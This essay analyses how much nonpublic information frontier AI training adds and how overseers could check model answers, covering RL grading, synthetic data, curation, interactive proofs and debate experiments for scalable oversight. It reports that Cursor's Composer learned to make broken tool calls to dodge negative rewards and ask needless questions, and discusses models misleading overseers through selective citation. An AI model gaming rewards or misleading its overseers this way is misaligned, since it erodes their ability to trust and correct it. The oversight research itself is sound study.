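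Conversely, training can give a model private information even when pass@k shows no new ability. In the earlier example, a company's unpublished trial found that a drug didn't work, although public evidence gave it a 90% chance of working. Suppose a base model reflects that evidence and answers "it works" 90% of the time and "it failed" 10%. In 64 attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of answering "it failed" at least once.

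If the company grades the model's answers against its own files, reinforcement learning will soon make the model answer "it failed" every time. The grades supply the 3.3 bits of information that the base model lacked about which answer was right, even though, by the logic of pass@k, training has only made an existing answer more probable.

In mathematics, a reader can check whether a correct answer rests on valid reasoning, so the problem does not arise in the same way. An unpublished trial result doesn't follow from any public reasoning, so the experiments on mathematics can't show that reinforcement learning never adds facts.

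Reinforcement learning is still a slow way to teach facts that a model is unlikely to guess. A model could find a secret three-digit code by trial and error, but it would never find a 256-bit key that way. In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou and An (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models new facts from documents. When all of a model's own attempts failed, there was nothing to reward, so they inserted a correct answer among the attempts. The model then received the fact as text, and the reward only reinforced it.

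### Where the grades come from

The source of the grades matters more than whether the ability was new to the model. An overseer may lack information when a grade is based on a private file, whereas they lack computation when the model learns a skill from public rules.

Developers spend heavily on reinforcement learning environments. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, a collaboration with the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. The FAQ cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

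In mathematics and programming, the grader may be a proof checker, which tests every step of a formal proof, or a compiler, which rejects code that breaks a language's rules. Such graders add no facts about the world, because anyone with the rules can compute the same result. Program tests can be an exception, since they may encode what a particular customer wanted.

When a task has no single right answer, a developer can ask professionals to write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. A tax adviser's rubric might give credit for noticing that a certain deduction often triggers an audit. The rubric adds outside information once, when the adviser writes it. If the adviser instead grades each answer, every grade can add more, including judgements that the adviser couldn't put into words. An overseer could hire another adviser, but that adviser might reward different points,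 so the overseer still wouldn't know what the developer had taught the model.

Simulated workplaces let a model practise on copies of real software. According to SemiAnalysis, which covers the AI industry, a copy of a website such as DoorDash often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds to train its ChatGPT agent. Barber and Denain report growing demand for office tasks such as navigating Salesforce, a sales program, filing reports and editing spreadsheets.

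A copy of a public website contains little that an outsider couldn't learn by visiting the original. Its designers also choose the tasks and decide what counts as finishing them, but an overseer could make similar decisions. Two hundred copies would cost about $4 million, so the main obstacle is money. A simulation contains more private information if its designers base it on one company's internal records or procedures.

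A physical experiment is the clearest source of new facts about the world. If a model proposes a chemical compound and a laboratory tests it, the result may depend on details that no public document contains. An overseer with only a computer might never predict that result, but one with a laboratory could repeat the experiment if they knew which compound the developer had tested. A live user's reaction usually can't be reproduced this way.

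### Training on users' reactions

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on such reactions. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and Cursor uses the accepted and rejected suggestions for reinforcement learning. The paper reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. At one bit per request, that would be up to 50 megabytes a day, but the actual figure is lower because Tab shows a suggestion only when its confidence is high enough.

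Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company gives new versions of the model to users and combines their responses into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor can release a new version every five hours. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5, the new training made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

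According to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS, Cursor uses live reactions because the person supervising the model, unlike a computer, is not easy to simulate. A user's response can depend on an unpublished project, a deadline or a colleague's habits. The reaction therefore adds outside information, as does any private code the user has shared.

It isn't clear how much of this information the model keeps. Combining many responses favours lessons that apply to many users, such as how large an edit people will accept. The model is less likely to keep a fact about a single company. An overseer could learn some of the general lessons by recruiting programmers, but couldn't easily match the volume of Cursor's data.

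Users' reactions also teach a model things that have little to do with good code. According to the daily.dev summary, Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions instead of making edits that users might dislike.

### Whether a preference is knowledge

Developers may now need far fewer human choices. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues reported that a new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match standard training on 200,000. At one bit per choice, the choices would contain less than 2.5 kilobytes of information instead of 25.

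Standard training collects choices between answers from the original model. The new method keeps updating both the language model and the reward model as choices arrive. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers. Then 100 small networks attached to the reward model predict which answer would win in each possible pairing, and the method collects a choice on the pair where their predictions vary most. This avoids pairs such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would teach the model almost nothing.

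However, a reward model simulated these human choices and also judged the final results. The model was based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from real human feedback. Real people may be less consistent and may disagree with one another, so the reduction in the number of choices needed could be smaller in practice. The paper's larger claim, that a million choices could be as effective as a billion, is an extrapolation from the measured curves.

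Even if the saving holds for people, it reduces only the number of choices they need to make. The experiment also used 200,000 training prompts from an internal Google collection, and the researchers deliberately left out some details needed to reproduce the method. So a developer can need very little human feedback and still rely on ingredients that outsiders lack.

The amount of feedback also doesn't show what information it contains. Some feedback only reflects what people want. A preference for short answers, for example, teaches the model nothing about medicine or law. But that preference is itself information that may not be in the public record. An overseer would need it to predict how the model will write, though not to check whether a medical claim is true.

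Other preferences contain evidence about the subject. One of the DeepMind prompts asks how far a person walked if walking at 14 kilometres an hour instead of 10 would have taken them 20 kilometres further. Anyone can confirm by calculation that a rater who prefers the answer "50 km" is correct. But a doctor who prefers one diagnosis to another may be drawing on hundreds of unpublished cases, and an overseer may be unable to reconstruct that evidence.

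A single choice can also reflect both taste and evidence. The doctor may pick an answer because its diagnosis is better, because it is easier to read, or both. The reward model is not given the reason for the choice, so it may learn to reward readability even when the doctor chose the answer for its diagnosis.

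## Whether outsiders could rebuild the synthetic data, the curation and the model

Developers produce synthetic data and curated datasets mostly by running programs on material they already have, whereas human choices, users' reactions and laboratory results come from outside the computer. An outsider with the same programs and material could run the programs again, given enough computing power. But the programs may draw on private material, and the only direct way to see how much that matters is to build models without it.

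### What synthetic data can carry in

Some synthetic data restates public documents. Hugging Face made FineTranslations, a dataset from early 2026, by having Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 translate web pages from more than 500 languages into English. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the sources for the newest version of the Swiss open-data model. The dataset made up 2.8% of the text in the first two stages of additional pretraining and 5.9% in the third. For the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the model, that comes to about 75 billion tokens.

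An outsider can download the web pages and Gemma 3 and repeat the translation. The 75 billion tokens therefore add only the prompt, the settings and the random seed to the residual information, which together are probably a few kilobytes.

A translation can still add information that the original page lacked. If a page misspells a drug's name, Gemma 3 has to pick the most likely drug, and its choice depends on training data that Google hasn't published. Some of Google's private information could reach Apertus this way. Outsiders would have that information too, because they have Gemma 3's weights, but they could not trace it to its source.

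The position is worse if an internal model wrote the text. Suppose a developer trains such a model on the memo about the failed drug trial, then has it write 10,000 patient leaflets. Together, the leaflets carry the same 3.3 bits about the trial as the memo, because processing cannot add information about it. But a new model is far more likely to memorise the trial's failure from 10,000 leaflets than from one memo.

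If the developer sells access to the model that wrote the text, outsiders can query it too, at least for a while. OpenAI released one such model only in September 2026, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile of it by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, already lists it as deprecated. Outsiders have never been able to query the unnamed internal models that OpenAI used to make GPT-6 Astra.

Private information can also enter when a model that has seen only public data writes the text and someone else decides what to keep. Suppose the model writes "the drug worked" and "the drug failed" for each of 64 unpublished trials, and a company deletes the false sentence in each pair. If public evidence made both outcomes equally likely, the remaining sentences carry 64 bits of private information, although the model wrote every word. In general, keeping a fraction q of N outputs can carry at most

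N × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

bits. Keeping a tenth of a million answers can therefore add up to 59 kilobytes.

If a program checks the answers, the only ingredient it adds is its own code. The Apertus developers used such programs to train their models on long documents. One program generates questions about how many times certain words occur in a public document. Another shuffles a document's sections, and the task is to restore their original order. The right answers follow from the document, so the developers did not need a person or a stronger model to supply them.

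*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can improve by training on synthetic text with no outside check. The experiment started with two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights. One copy wrote text and the other trained on it. The writer got a higher reward when a round of training made the learner better at predicting all the text written so far. After this training, the learner's average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 73.9 to 76.7. When both models started with random weights, the procedure had essentially no effect.

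The gain therefore seems to come from reworking what GPT-2 had already learned, which anyone with its weights and the researchers' code could repeat. But the evidence is modest. Text from a writer that received no training raised the score almost as much, to 76.0. About four-fifths of the gain came from one grammar test, on which the original model's results varied a lot between runs. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

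### How much information curation contains

Suppose a developer keeps half of ten billion documents, deciding on each one separately and without any rule. An outsider would need about ten billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, of information to learn which documents the developer kept. The 100 million pass-or-fail grades in the earlier example could contain at most one-hundredth of that.

Developers use a program to score each document and keep those above a threshold, rather than making ten billion unrelated decisions. For FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 dataset of educational web pages, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. It then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the grades and ran it on the remaining pages. Each grade has six possible values, so it contains at most 2.6 bits, and all the grades together take up no more than 149 kilobytes. The classifier's billions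 of further decisions add no information, because anyone with the grades and the training code can recompute them.

| How the developer chooses among ten billion documents | Most information the choice can carry |
|---|---|
| Unrelated decisions that keep half | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Unrelated decisions that keep a tenth | 586 megabytes |
| A classifier trained on 460,000 grades from 0 to 5 | 149 kilobytes, plus code |
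| The same classifier, with grades from a model that anyone can download | A prompt, settings and a seed, plus code |
| One of 17 ready-made collections | About 4 bits |

A small amount of information, even the single bit needed to choose between two rules, can still change the result a great deal. To respect website owners who don't want AI companies to use their pages, the Apertus developers compared two rules for MINT-1T, a large collection of images and text. Keeping only images from websites whose preferences were on record would have removed about 96% of the collection. Excluding only images from websites known to have objected removed about 2%.

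Filtering also had large effects on test scores in early experiments. With the same amount of training, a small model scored 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when trained on FineWeb-Edu, and 33% when trained on the unfiltered pages. On ARC, a test of school science, it scored 57% instead of 46%. DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project by a large group of academic and industry researchers, kept about the top tenth of its web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those pages came within about two percentage points of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter version on MMLU, using less than a sixth of the computation.

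A secret filter could therefore save a developer much computation. But an overseer only needs a filter that works about as well, and these two are public.

Su and colleagues also developed a method of selection that needs no grades. It favours sources with high epiplexity, meaning those from which a model of limited size still has a lot of structure to learn. If a token costs eight bits to encode when the model first sees it and three bits after training, the model has learned about five bits from it. To predict such gains during training, the method fits a curve to the model's loss on each source:

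L(n) = ε + βn^(−α),

where n is the number of tokens the model has seen from the source, ε is the lowest loss it could reach, and α and β set how fast the loss falls. If the sources don't affect one another, the expected gain from one more token is

α(L − ε).

The gain is large when the loss is still well above its floor and falling steeply. Suppose one source has an α of 0.3 and a loss 1 above its floor, and a second has an α of 0.1 and a loss 2 above its floor. Their expected gains are 0.3 and 0.2. The method samples each source in proportion to e raised to the power of its gain, so the first makes up about 52% of the next batch and the second about 48%. The full version also estimates how much training on one source helps with another, but few of the estimated effects were strong.

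The researchers tested the new method on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens, averaged 43.3% on ten tests with the new method, 42.8% with an earlier selection method, and 42.2% with sampling in proportion to each source's size. With a model a tenth as large, the new method and the earlier one were nearly tied. The sampling rates change throughout training, but the text, the code and the seed determine them, so an outsider could recompute them all.

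Their experiments with an older public collection, the Pile, show that choosing training data well may take little information. A small model trained only on the Pile's largest part, ordinary web pages from Common Crawl, did better than one trained with the earlier selection method on all 17 parts. Naming one part out of 17 takes about four bits, although finding the right one requires training models.

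Curation can add information that outsiders lack if the grades come from private records. For example, a developer could label a web page as useful when users accepted answers that drew on it. If the classifier were trained on 460,000 such yes-or-no labels, it would depend on up to 58 kilobytes of information that no outsider could recompute.

Some well-known public filters depend indirectly on undisclosed data. Half of the good examples used to train DCLM's classifier came from a collection written largely by GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI has never published. Hugging Face later filtered the DCLM pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on grades from Llama 3, another model with undisclosed training data. The resulting dataset supplied 47.5% of the text in Apertus 1.5's first two training stages. The pages come from the public web, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 influenced which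 of them were used to train Apertus.

### How far open-data models trail the frontier

If public material contains nearly everything that matters, a developer who uses only public material should be able to build a model about as good as the best. Several groups have tried, but "open" models differ in what their developers release. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, from open-recipe models, whose developers also release the code, the settings and either the data or instructions for rebuilding it. Only open-recipe models can test whether public material is enough, because open-weight releases often leave out the exact data mixture, the filters, the order of training and the rejected sources, as *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes.

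Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores models from 0 to 100 on access to the weights, data and methods. The leaders, at 89, include Apertus, the Olmo 3 family from the Seattle nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and K2 Think V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. They get full marks for access to their data and lose points only because of licence conditions. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gets 83 because the company describes its full data mixture but shares only some of the data, though a substantial part.

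The firm also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine difficult tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Olmo 3 and Apertus have no current score. K2 Think V2 has an estimated score of 11, according to Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2*, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 14. NVIDIA's largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scores 12, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*, compared with a median of 24 for large open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 57 at its highest setting on a nearly identical version of the index.

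| Model | What the developer discloses about training data | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think V2 | All of the data | 11 (estimate) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Much of the data | 12 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | The full mixture and much of the data | 14 |
| Median large open-weight model | Varies | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broad categories | 57 |

The gap is very large, but it varies from test to test. Nemotron 3 Ultra correctly answers 86.7% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, while experts with doctorates average 65%. But it scores only 0.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of complex command-line tasks, and 1.1% on a test of whether the maintainers of real software projects would accept its code.

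The gap looked much smaller on older tests. When NVIDIA released the model in June, it scored 47.7 on an earlier version of the Intelligence Index, compared with 53.9 for Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). A defender of the compression view could cite the science questions, where public text seems to be enough, while an opponent could cite long practical tasks, the kind for which frontier developers build private environments.

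Among small models, open data does much better. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion of them for each token. Its developers have released the data mixtures and code for every main stage of training, and it matches or beats open-weight models that use a similar number of parameters per token. *Puro-2B* also finds that several open-recipe models with 2 to 3 billion parameters do as well as open-weight models of their size on some tests. Xu and colleagues say that open-recipe models in general still trail open-weight ones, but their own 8-billion-parameter model beat every model they compared it with at following instructions.

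### Smaller budgets and borrowed teachers

The groups that publish their data usually have much less computing power than OpenAI or Google. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens across both versions, took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports 20 trillion tokens of pretraining for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time, so that model took about the same number of operations. The imaginary trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would take nearly nine times as many.

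OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot calculate the true ratio. The company charges $50 per million output tokens, more than 20 times the typical price for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The higher price may reflect a much larger model, but prices also cover research costs and profit.

The shortage of computing power limits what these groups can finish. The Apertus developers trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 on half as many tokens as they had planned, to free computers for their next project. Ai2, by contrast, extended an earlier reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3 by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. Data Phoenix reports that the resulting model, Olmo 3.1, gained more than 5 points on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. Longer training with the same recipe therefore closed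 part of a gap that might have been attributed to missing data.

Outsiders' smaller budgets make private ingredients look more important than they are. Borrowed training data makes them look less important, because many "open" datasets contain text generated by models trained on private material.

Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by the model's developers, says they released its full training data and code. To teach the model to reason step by step, Ai2 used worked solutions that came largely from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ai2 then trained Olmo on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer those from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 used many answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which outsiders can't download.

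Anyone can now download these answers, so an overseer who wants to rebuild Olmo 3 has all the data. But Olmo 3 doesn't show what a developer could do with public human writing alone. Alibaba and OpenAI may have relied on paid experts, private environments and users' conversations to build models that gave such good answers. When Ai2 published the answers, any private knowledge in them became public. NVIDIA's model has a similar problem, because the company trained it to imitate several teacher models.

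Fast imitation doesn't necessarily show that outsiders can replace most of frontier developers' ingredients. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. In September 2026, however, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of training on American models' outputs on an industrial scale. People familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) that this was one of several reasons for their progress. If the agencies are even partly right, a fast imitator may have copied the results of private ingredients instead of replacing them with public ones, and some of those results may have reached Olmo 3 through Alibaba's models.

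### Removing one ingredient at a time

A cleaner experiment would keep computing power equal and change only the ingredients. A developer would train one model with everything, then train others that each lack one ingredient, such as the licensed archives or the users' conversations. Public text or tasks would replace the missing ingredient, so that every model received the same amount of training. With six nonpublic ingredients, this would take seven runs. Some ingredients may matter only when another is missing, so a fuller test would try every combination, which would take 64 runs.

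The most useful comparison for an overseer would include the full model, a model trained without the nonpublic ingredient, and a model trained on a substitute that outsiders could buy or build. Suppose the full model scores 70 on a medical test, the model without the developer's medical feedback scores 60, and the one with feedback from other doctors scores 69. The developer's feedback would add ten points, of which outsiders could recover nine. The developer should also test the models on questions whose answers appear only in the missing material, because an average score might barely change when a model loses a few thousand facts, even if those are the facts an overseer can't check.

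Only a frontier developer has the material to run this experiment at full scale. Smaller experiments have tested parts of it, usually using public material instead of private material.

The Apertus developers chose their data by testing each new source on a small model. They first trained the model for 40,000 steps on ordinary web pages and then for 10,000 on educational ones. For each new source, they repeated the run, replacing 30% of the data in the last 10,000 steps with that source, and generally accepted it only if the scores improved. A frontier developer could run the same test on a private archive.

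In the first attempt at the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, the team also accidentally left out the best English web pages and the mathematics and code data. The software missed the files because they were in several people's personal directories and nobody had a complete list. The model's loss on text eventually recovered, but its test scores did not. The missing data may not explain the whole decline, because the developers had also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, twice as high as in the original model.

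In 2025, The Common Pile trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, entirely on public-domain and openly licensed text. They performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which used similar amounts of computation but also learned from copyrighted text. For the first Llama, that text included the pirated books in Books3. This suggests that such books add little to average scores at that scale, but the Llama models date from 2023, before developers relied so heavily on environments and private feedback.

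Fan and colleagues (2025), some of whom also work on Apertus, removed pages from the training data if their owners had opted out of AI training (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*). This made almost no difference to general knowledge in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but removing major biomedical publishers made the models worse at medical questions. One would expect this if most web pages have substitutes and some specialist sources do not.

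Ai2's FlexOlmo design makes some of these comparisons possible without retraining the whole model. Each owner of a private dataset trains a separate module on it, starting from a shared public model, and the modules then work together. Users can switch a module off and see how the answers change. In Ai2's tests, adding the modules raised the public model's average score by 41% in relative terms. The modules also added parameters and training, so not all of that gain can be attributed to the private data. The "private" datasets in the tests were also mostly public stand-ins.

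Ai2 reported in July 2026 that Danish Foundation Models, a project to build Danish language models, is using FlexOlmo as the basis for a more efficient design that pools expertise without pooling sensitive data. If Danish institutions train modules on records that nobody else has, switching off one of those modules would remove a nonpublic ingredient from a working model. To separate the effect of the records from the effect of the extra training, the project would also need a module of the same size trained for just as long on public text.

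## What missing information changes for checking a model's answers

If private archives and paid experts account for part of a frontier model's advantage, an overseer may not be able to check every surprising answer by asking for an explanation and seeing whether it holds up. This can work well when the overseer lacks only computation. But when the overseer lacks information the model was trained on, a detailed and consistent explanation may rest on a false fact that more careful reading won't reveal.

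### Checking a calculation on known inputs

A checker with little computing power can often verify a calculation that it couldn't perform itself. Suppose a company multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, and sends the product C to a customer. The ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. The customer can check C with a much faster test, which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s. They pick a random column r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. Each of these three products takes only 100 million multiplications.

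The two answers always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if C contains any error. After 20 tests with new random columns, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million, and the customer has done less than 1% as much work as the company.

Computer scientists have extended this idea to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Lecture slides by Jin (2024) describe a 2008 result of this kind by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. For a broad class of computations, the verifier needs nearly linear time, not much more than it takes to read the input.

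But the verifier must have the input. If A is the company's private sales ledger and the customer has only B and C, the customer can't run the test. If the company supplies an invented ledger and multiplies it correctly, every test will pass, because the tests check only the multiplication and not whether the sales figures are real.

### Checking what someone has learned from data

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) studied a verifier who doesn't have the prover's data but can draw a few examples from the same source. Shafer (2026) illustrates the problem in a lecture, *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, with a seller who claims to have collected plenty of good data and trained a good model on it, and a buyer who wants to check this without repeating the work.

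The buyer can easily measure how often the model is right. With 1,000 new examples, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points, however complicated the model is. But if the model is right 85% of the time, the buyer also needs to know whether a better one was possible. Formally, a rule h from a set of rules H is good enough if

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where L(h) is the share of examples that h gets wrong, L(H) is the lowest error rate that any rule in H can reach, and ε is the tolerance. Finding L(H) alone can take as many examples as learning the rule.

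The seller can help by giving the buyer evidence that no rule does much better. Suppose each rule predicts that patients recover if their dose is above some cutoff, and the seller's cutoff is wrong for 15% of patients. The seller shows that 15% of all patients took less than 20 milligrams and recovered, and another 15% took more than 30 milligrams and didn't. Any cutoff below 20 milligrams is wrong about everyone in the high-dose group, and any other cutoff is wrong about everyone in the low-dose group. Every cutoff is therefore wrong for at least 15% of patients, and the buyer only has to confirm the two percentages.

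For rules that combine d cutoffs, learning takes a number of examples at least proportional to d, while verification takes roughly √d. If d is 10,000, √d is 100. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a set of rules for which verification takes about as many examples as learning. Each of those rules labels half of all items 0, and in the hard case the true label is always 1. The best rule therefore gives the 0s to the items that come up least often, so the verifier has to learn which items are rare.

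*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) showed that if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, a fixed number of labelled examples is enough for any set of yes-or-no rules. But the number can't be zero. If a different dataset would support a more attractive claim than the seller's own, the seller can send exactly the messages that an honest seller with that dataset would send. A buyer who would believe the honest seller must then also believe the dishonest one, and unlimited computing power wouldn't help the buyer tell them apart.

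Even a few genuine examples can help a lot. In another protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier asks the prover for data the verifier can't collect, and mixes in questions whose answers it already has. The prover can't tell which questions are tests. An overseer with some genuine records from a private archive could check a developer's answers about the archive in a similar way.

### A proof, a figure and a judgement

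Suppose a developer trains a model on public text, private archives and experts' feedback. The model proves a theorem, reports a figure from an insurer's files, and judges that a car repair bill is padded.

To check a model's theorem, an overseer needs the proof, the axioms and a way to check each step. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it, and the overseer only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The check is the same whether the model found the proof or copied it from a private library. If the model gives no proof, the overseer can ask for one.

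The model's answer is that leaks accounted for 7% of the insurer's household claims in 2024, a figure the insurer has never published. To check it, the overseer needs the claim files or a random sample of them. If the figure is right, a random sample of 1,000 claims will contain between 54 and 86 leaks about 95% of the time, so finding 140 would be strong evidence against it. The developer must not choose the sample, because it could pick one that matches the model's answer.

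The figure's origin matters because the claim is about one insurer's files. If the model had said that leaks cause about 7% of household claims nationally, the overseer could have checked the figure with other insurers instead.

To check the model's answer about the repair bill, the overseer could hire another adjuster or send an investigator to the garage. If the model judges many bills, the overseer can also measure how often it is right. If investigators look into 200 bills that the model flagged and find that 160 were padded, the model's warnings are right about 80% of the time, give or take five or six percentage points. The overseer doesn't need to see any training data to learn this, because the model can be tested on new bills.

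Counting how often a model is right doesn't work for rare decisions, such as whether two particular companies should merge, so the source of its judgement matters more. Advice that draws on hundreds of past mergers deserves more trust than one consultant's opinion, but the model might word both the same way.

### Debates about a hidden text

Researchers have tested whether debate helps weak judges assess stronger models. In this method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. Some experiments hide a text from the judge, and others use a judge less capable than the debaters. Together they give some evidence about how well debate makes up for a judge's missing information or lesser ability.

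In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens but showed the judge only a question about the story and two possible answers. The debaters could quote from the story over three rounds, and a program marked each quote as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

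| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate closed most of the gap, but the verified quotes seem to have been the main reason. AI judges became less accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, because it was easier to lie. The judges did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together. The debaters were most useful for finding the right passages.

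A verified quote shows that a passage exists, but another passage may contradict it. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues note that judges couldn't easily tell whether a consultant was hiding contrary evidence or none existed. Only an opponent who has also read the story can expose a misleading quote. Even then, in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly.

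An overseer who relies on one model's account of a private archive is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. For a useful debate, the overseer would need a second party with access to the archive.

### Debates without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks of 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. On three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judges could not. Every judge except the weakest was more accurate on these tasks with debate than when answering alone, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves.

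Five other text-only tasks, including mathematics and logic, had no hidden article. On these tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no statistically significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. The weakest judge was also more accurate without debate.

The judge's mistakes help explain the difference. The researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had all the information it needed but made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. By contrast, in one of 12 failed debates about common misconceptions, the judge could not have decided without verified outside information.

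When debaters have information that the judge lacks, an unaided judge is a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who hears a debate about a hidden text has seen more of the text than one who answers alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from seeing a few passages instead of none. In their small experiment, they gave the debaters a calculator that the judge lacked, and treated access to tools as a separate kind of advantage. Unlike a calculator, which supplies only computation, a tool that searches a private database would also supply information.

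On code and logic tasks, a critic can help a judge who checks its claims. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges did far less checking once a critic joined in. A judge can check a claim about code by working through the program, but can't do the same for a claim about the contents of an archive it has never seen.

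Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people who lacked knowledge but had no hidden text to consult in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They collected 507 human judgements in five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In the basic debate experiment, people chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Listening to a single consultant didn't help.

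The starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers recruited about half of the judges from people with a false general belief about the topic. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may have been a return towards the average. After the debate, judges still gave the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

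AI judges did much better before the debate but gained less consistently from it. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the AI judges had probably learned most of the relevant facts in training.

People in this study ended well below the 88% that human judges reached with verified quotes in the story experiment. The tasks and people differed, so the quotes may not explain the whole gap. But a judge who hears two confident, conflicting statements of fact has little basis for choosing between them if no one can check either.

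### Why a model's weights are hard to quote

In the story experiments, a program compared every quote with the full text, so the judge didn't need to read the story but had to trust the program. Kenton and colleagues warn that real overseers may not have such a tool.

When a model answers from its weights, there is usually no text to compare the answer with. The weights don't record which document had which effect. If the model quotes a memo, an outsider who doesn't have the original can't tell whether the memo is real. If the model learned a pattern from thousands of experts' choices between answers, there may be no passage to quote.

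An information gap can be easier to close than a computational gap if the overseer can check the source. A program can quickly confirm that a sentence appears in a document, while a judge may fail to follow a difficult argument even when every step is written out. Without a source, the information gap can be much harder to close.

### Citations and searches of the training text

Developers can let a model look up documents as it answers and cite what it finds. An overseer can then read one page instead of searching millions, but still needs access to the cited document and has to check that the passage supports the answer. The model can also mislead the overseer by citing selectively.

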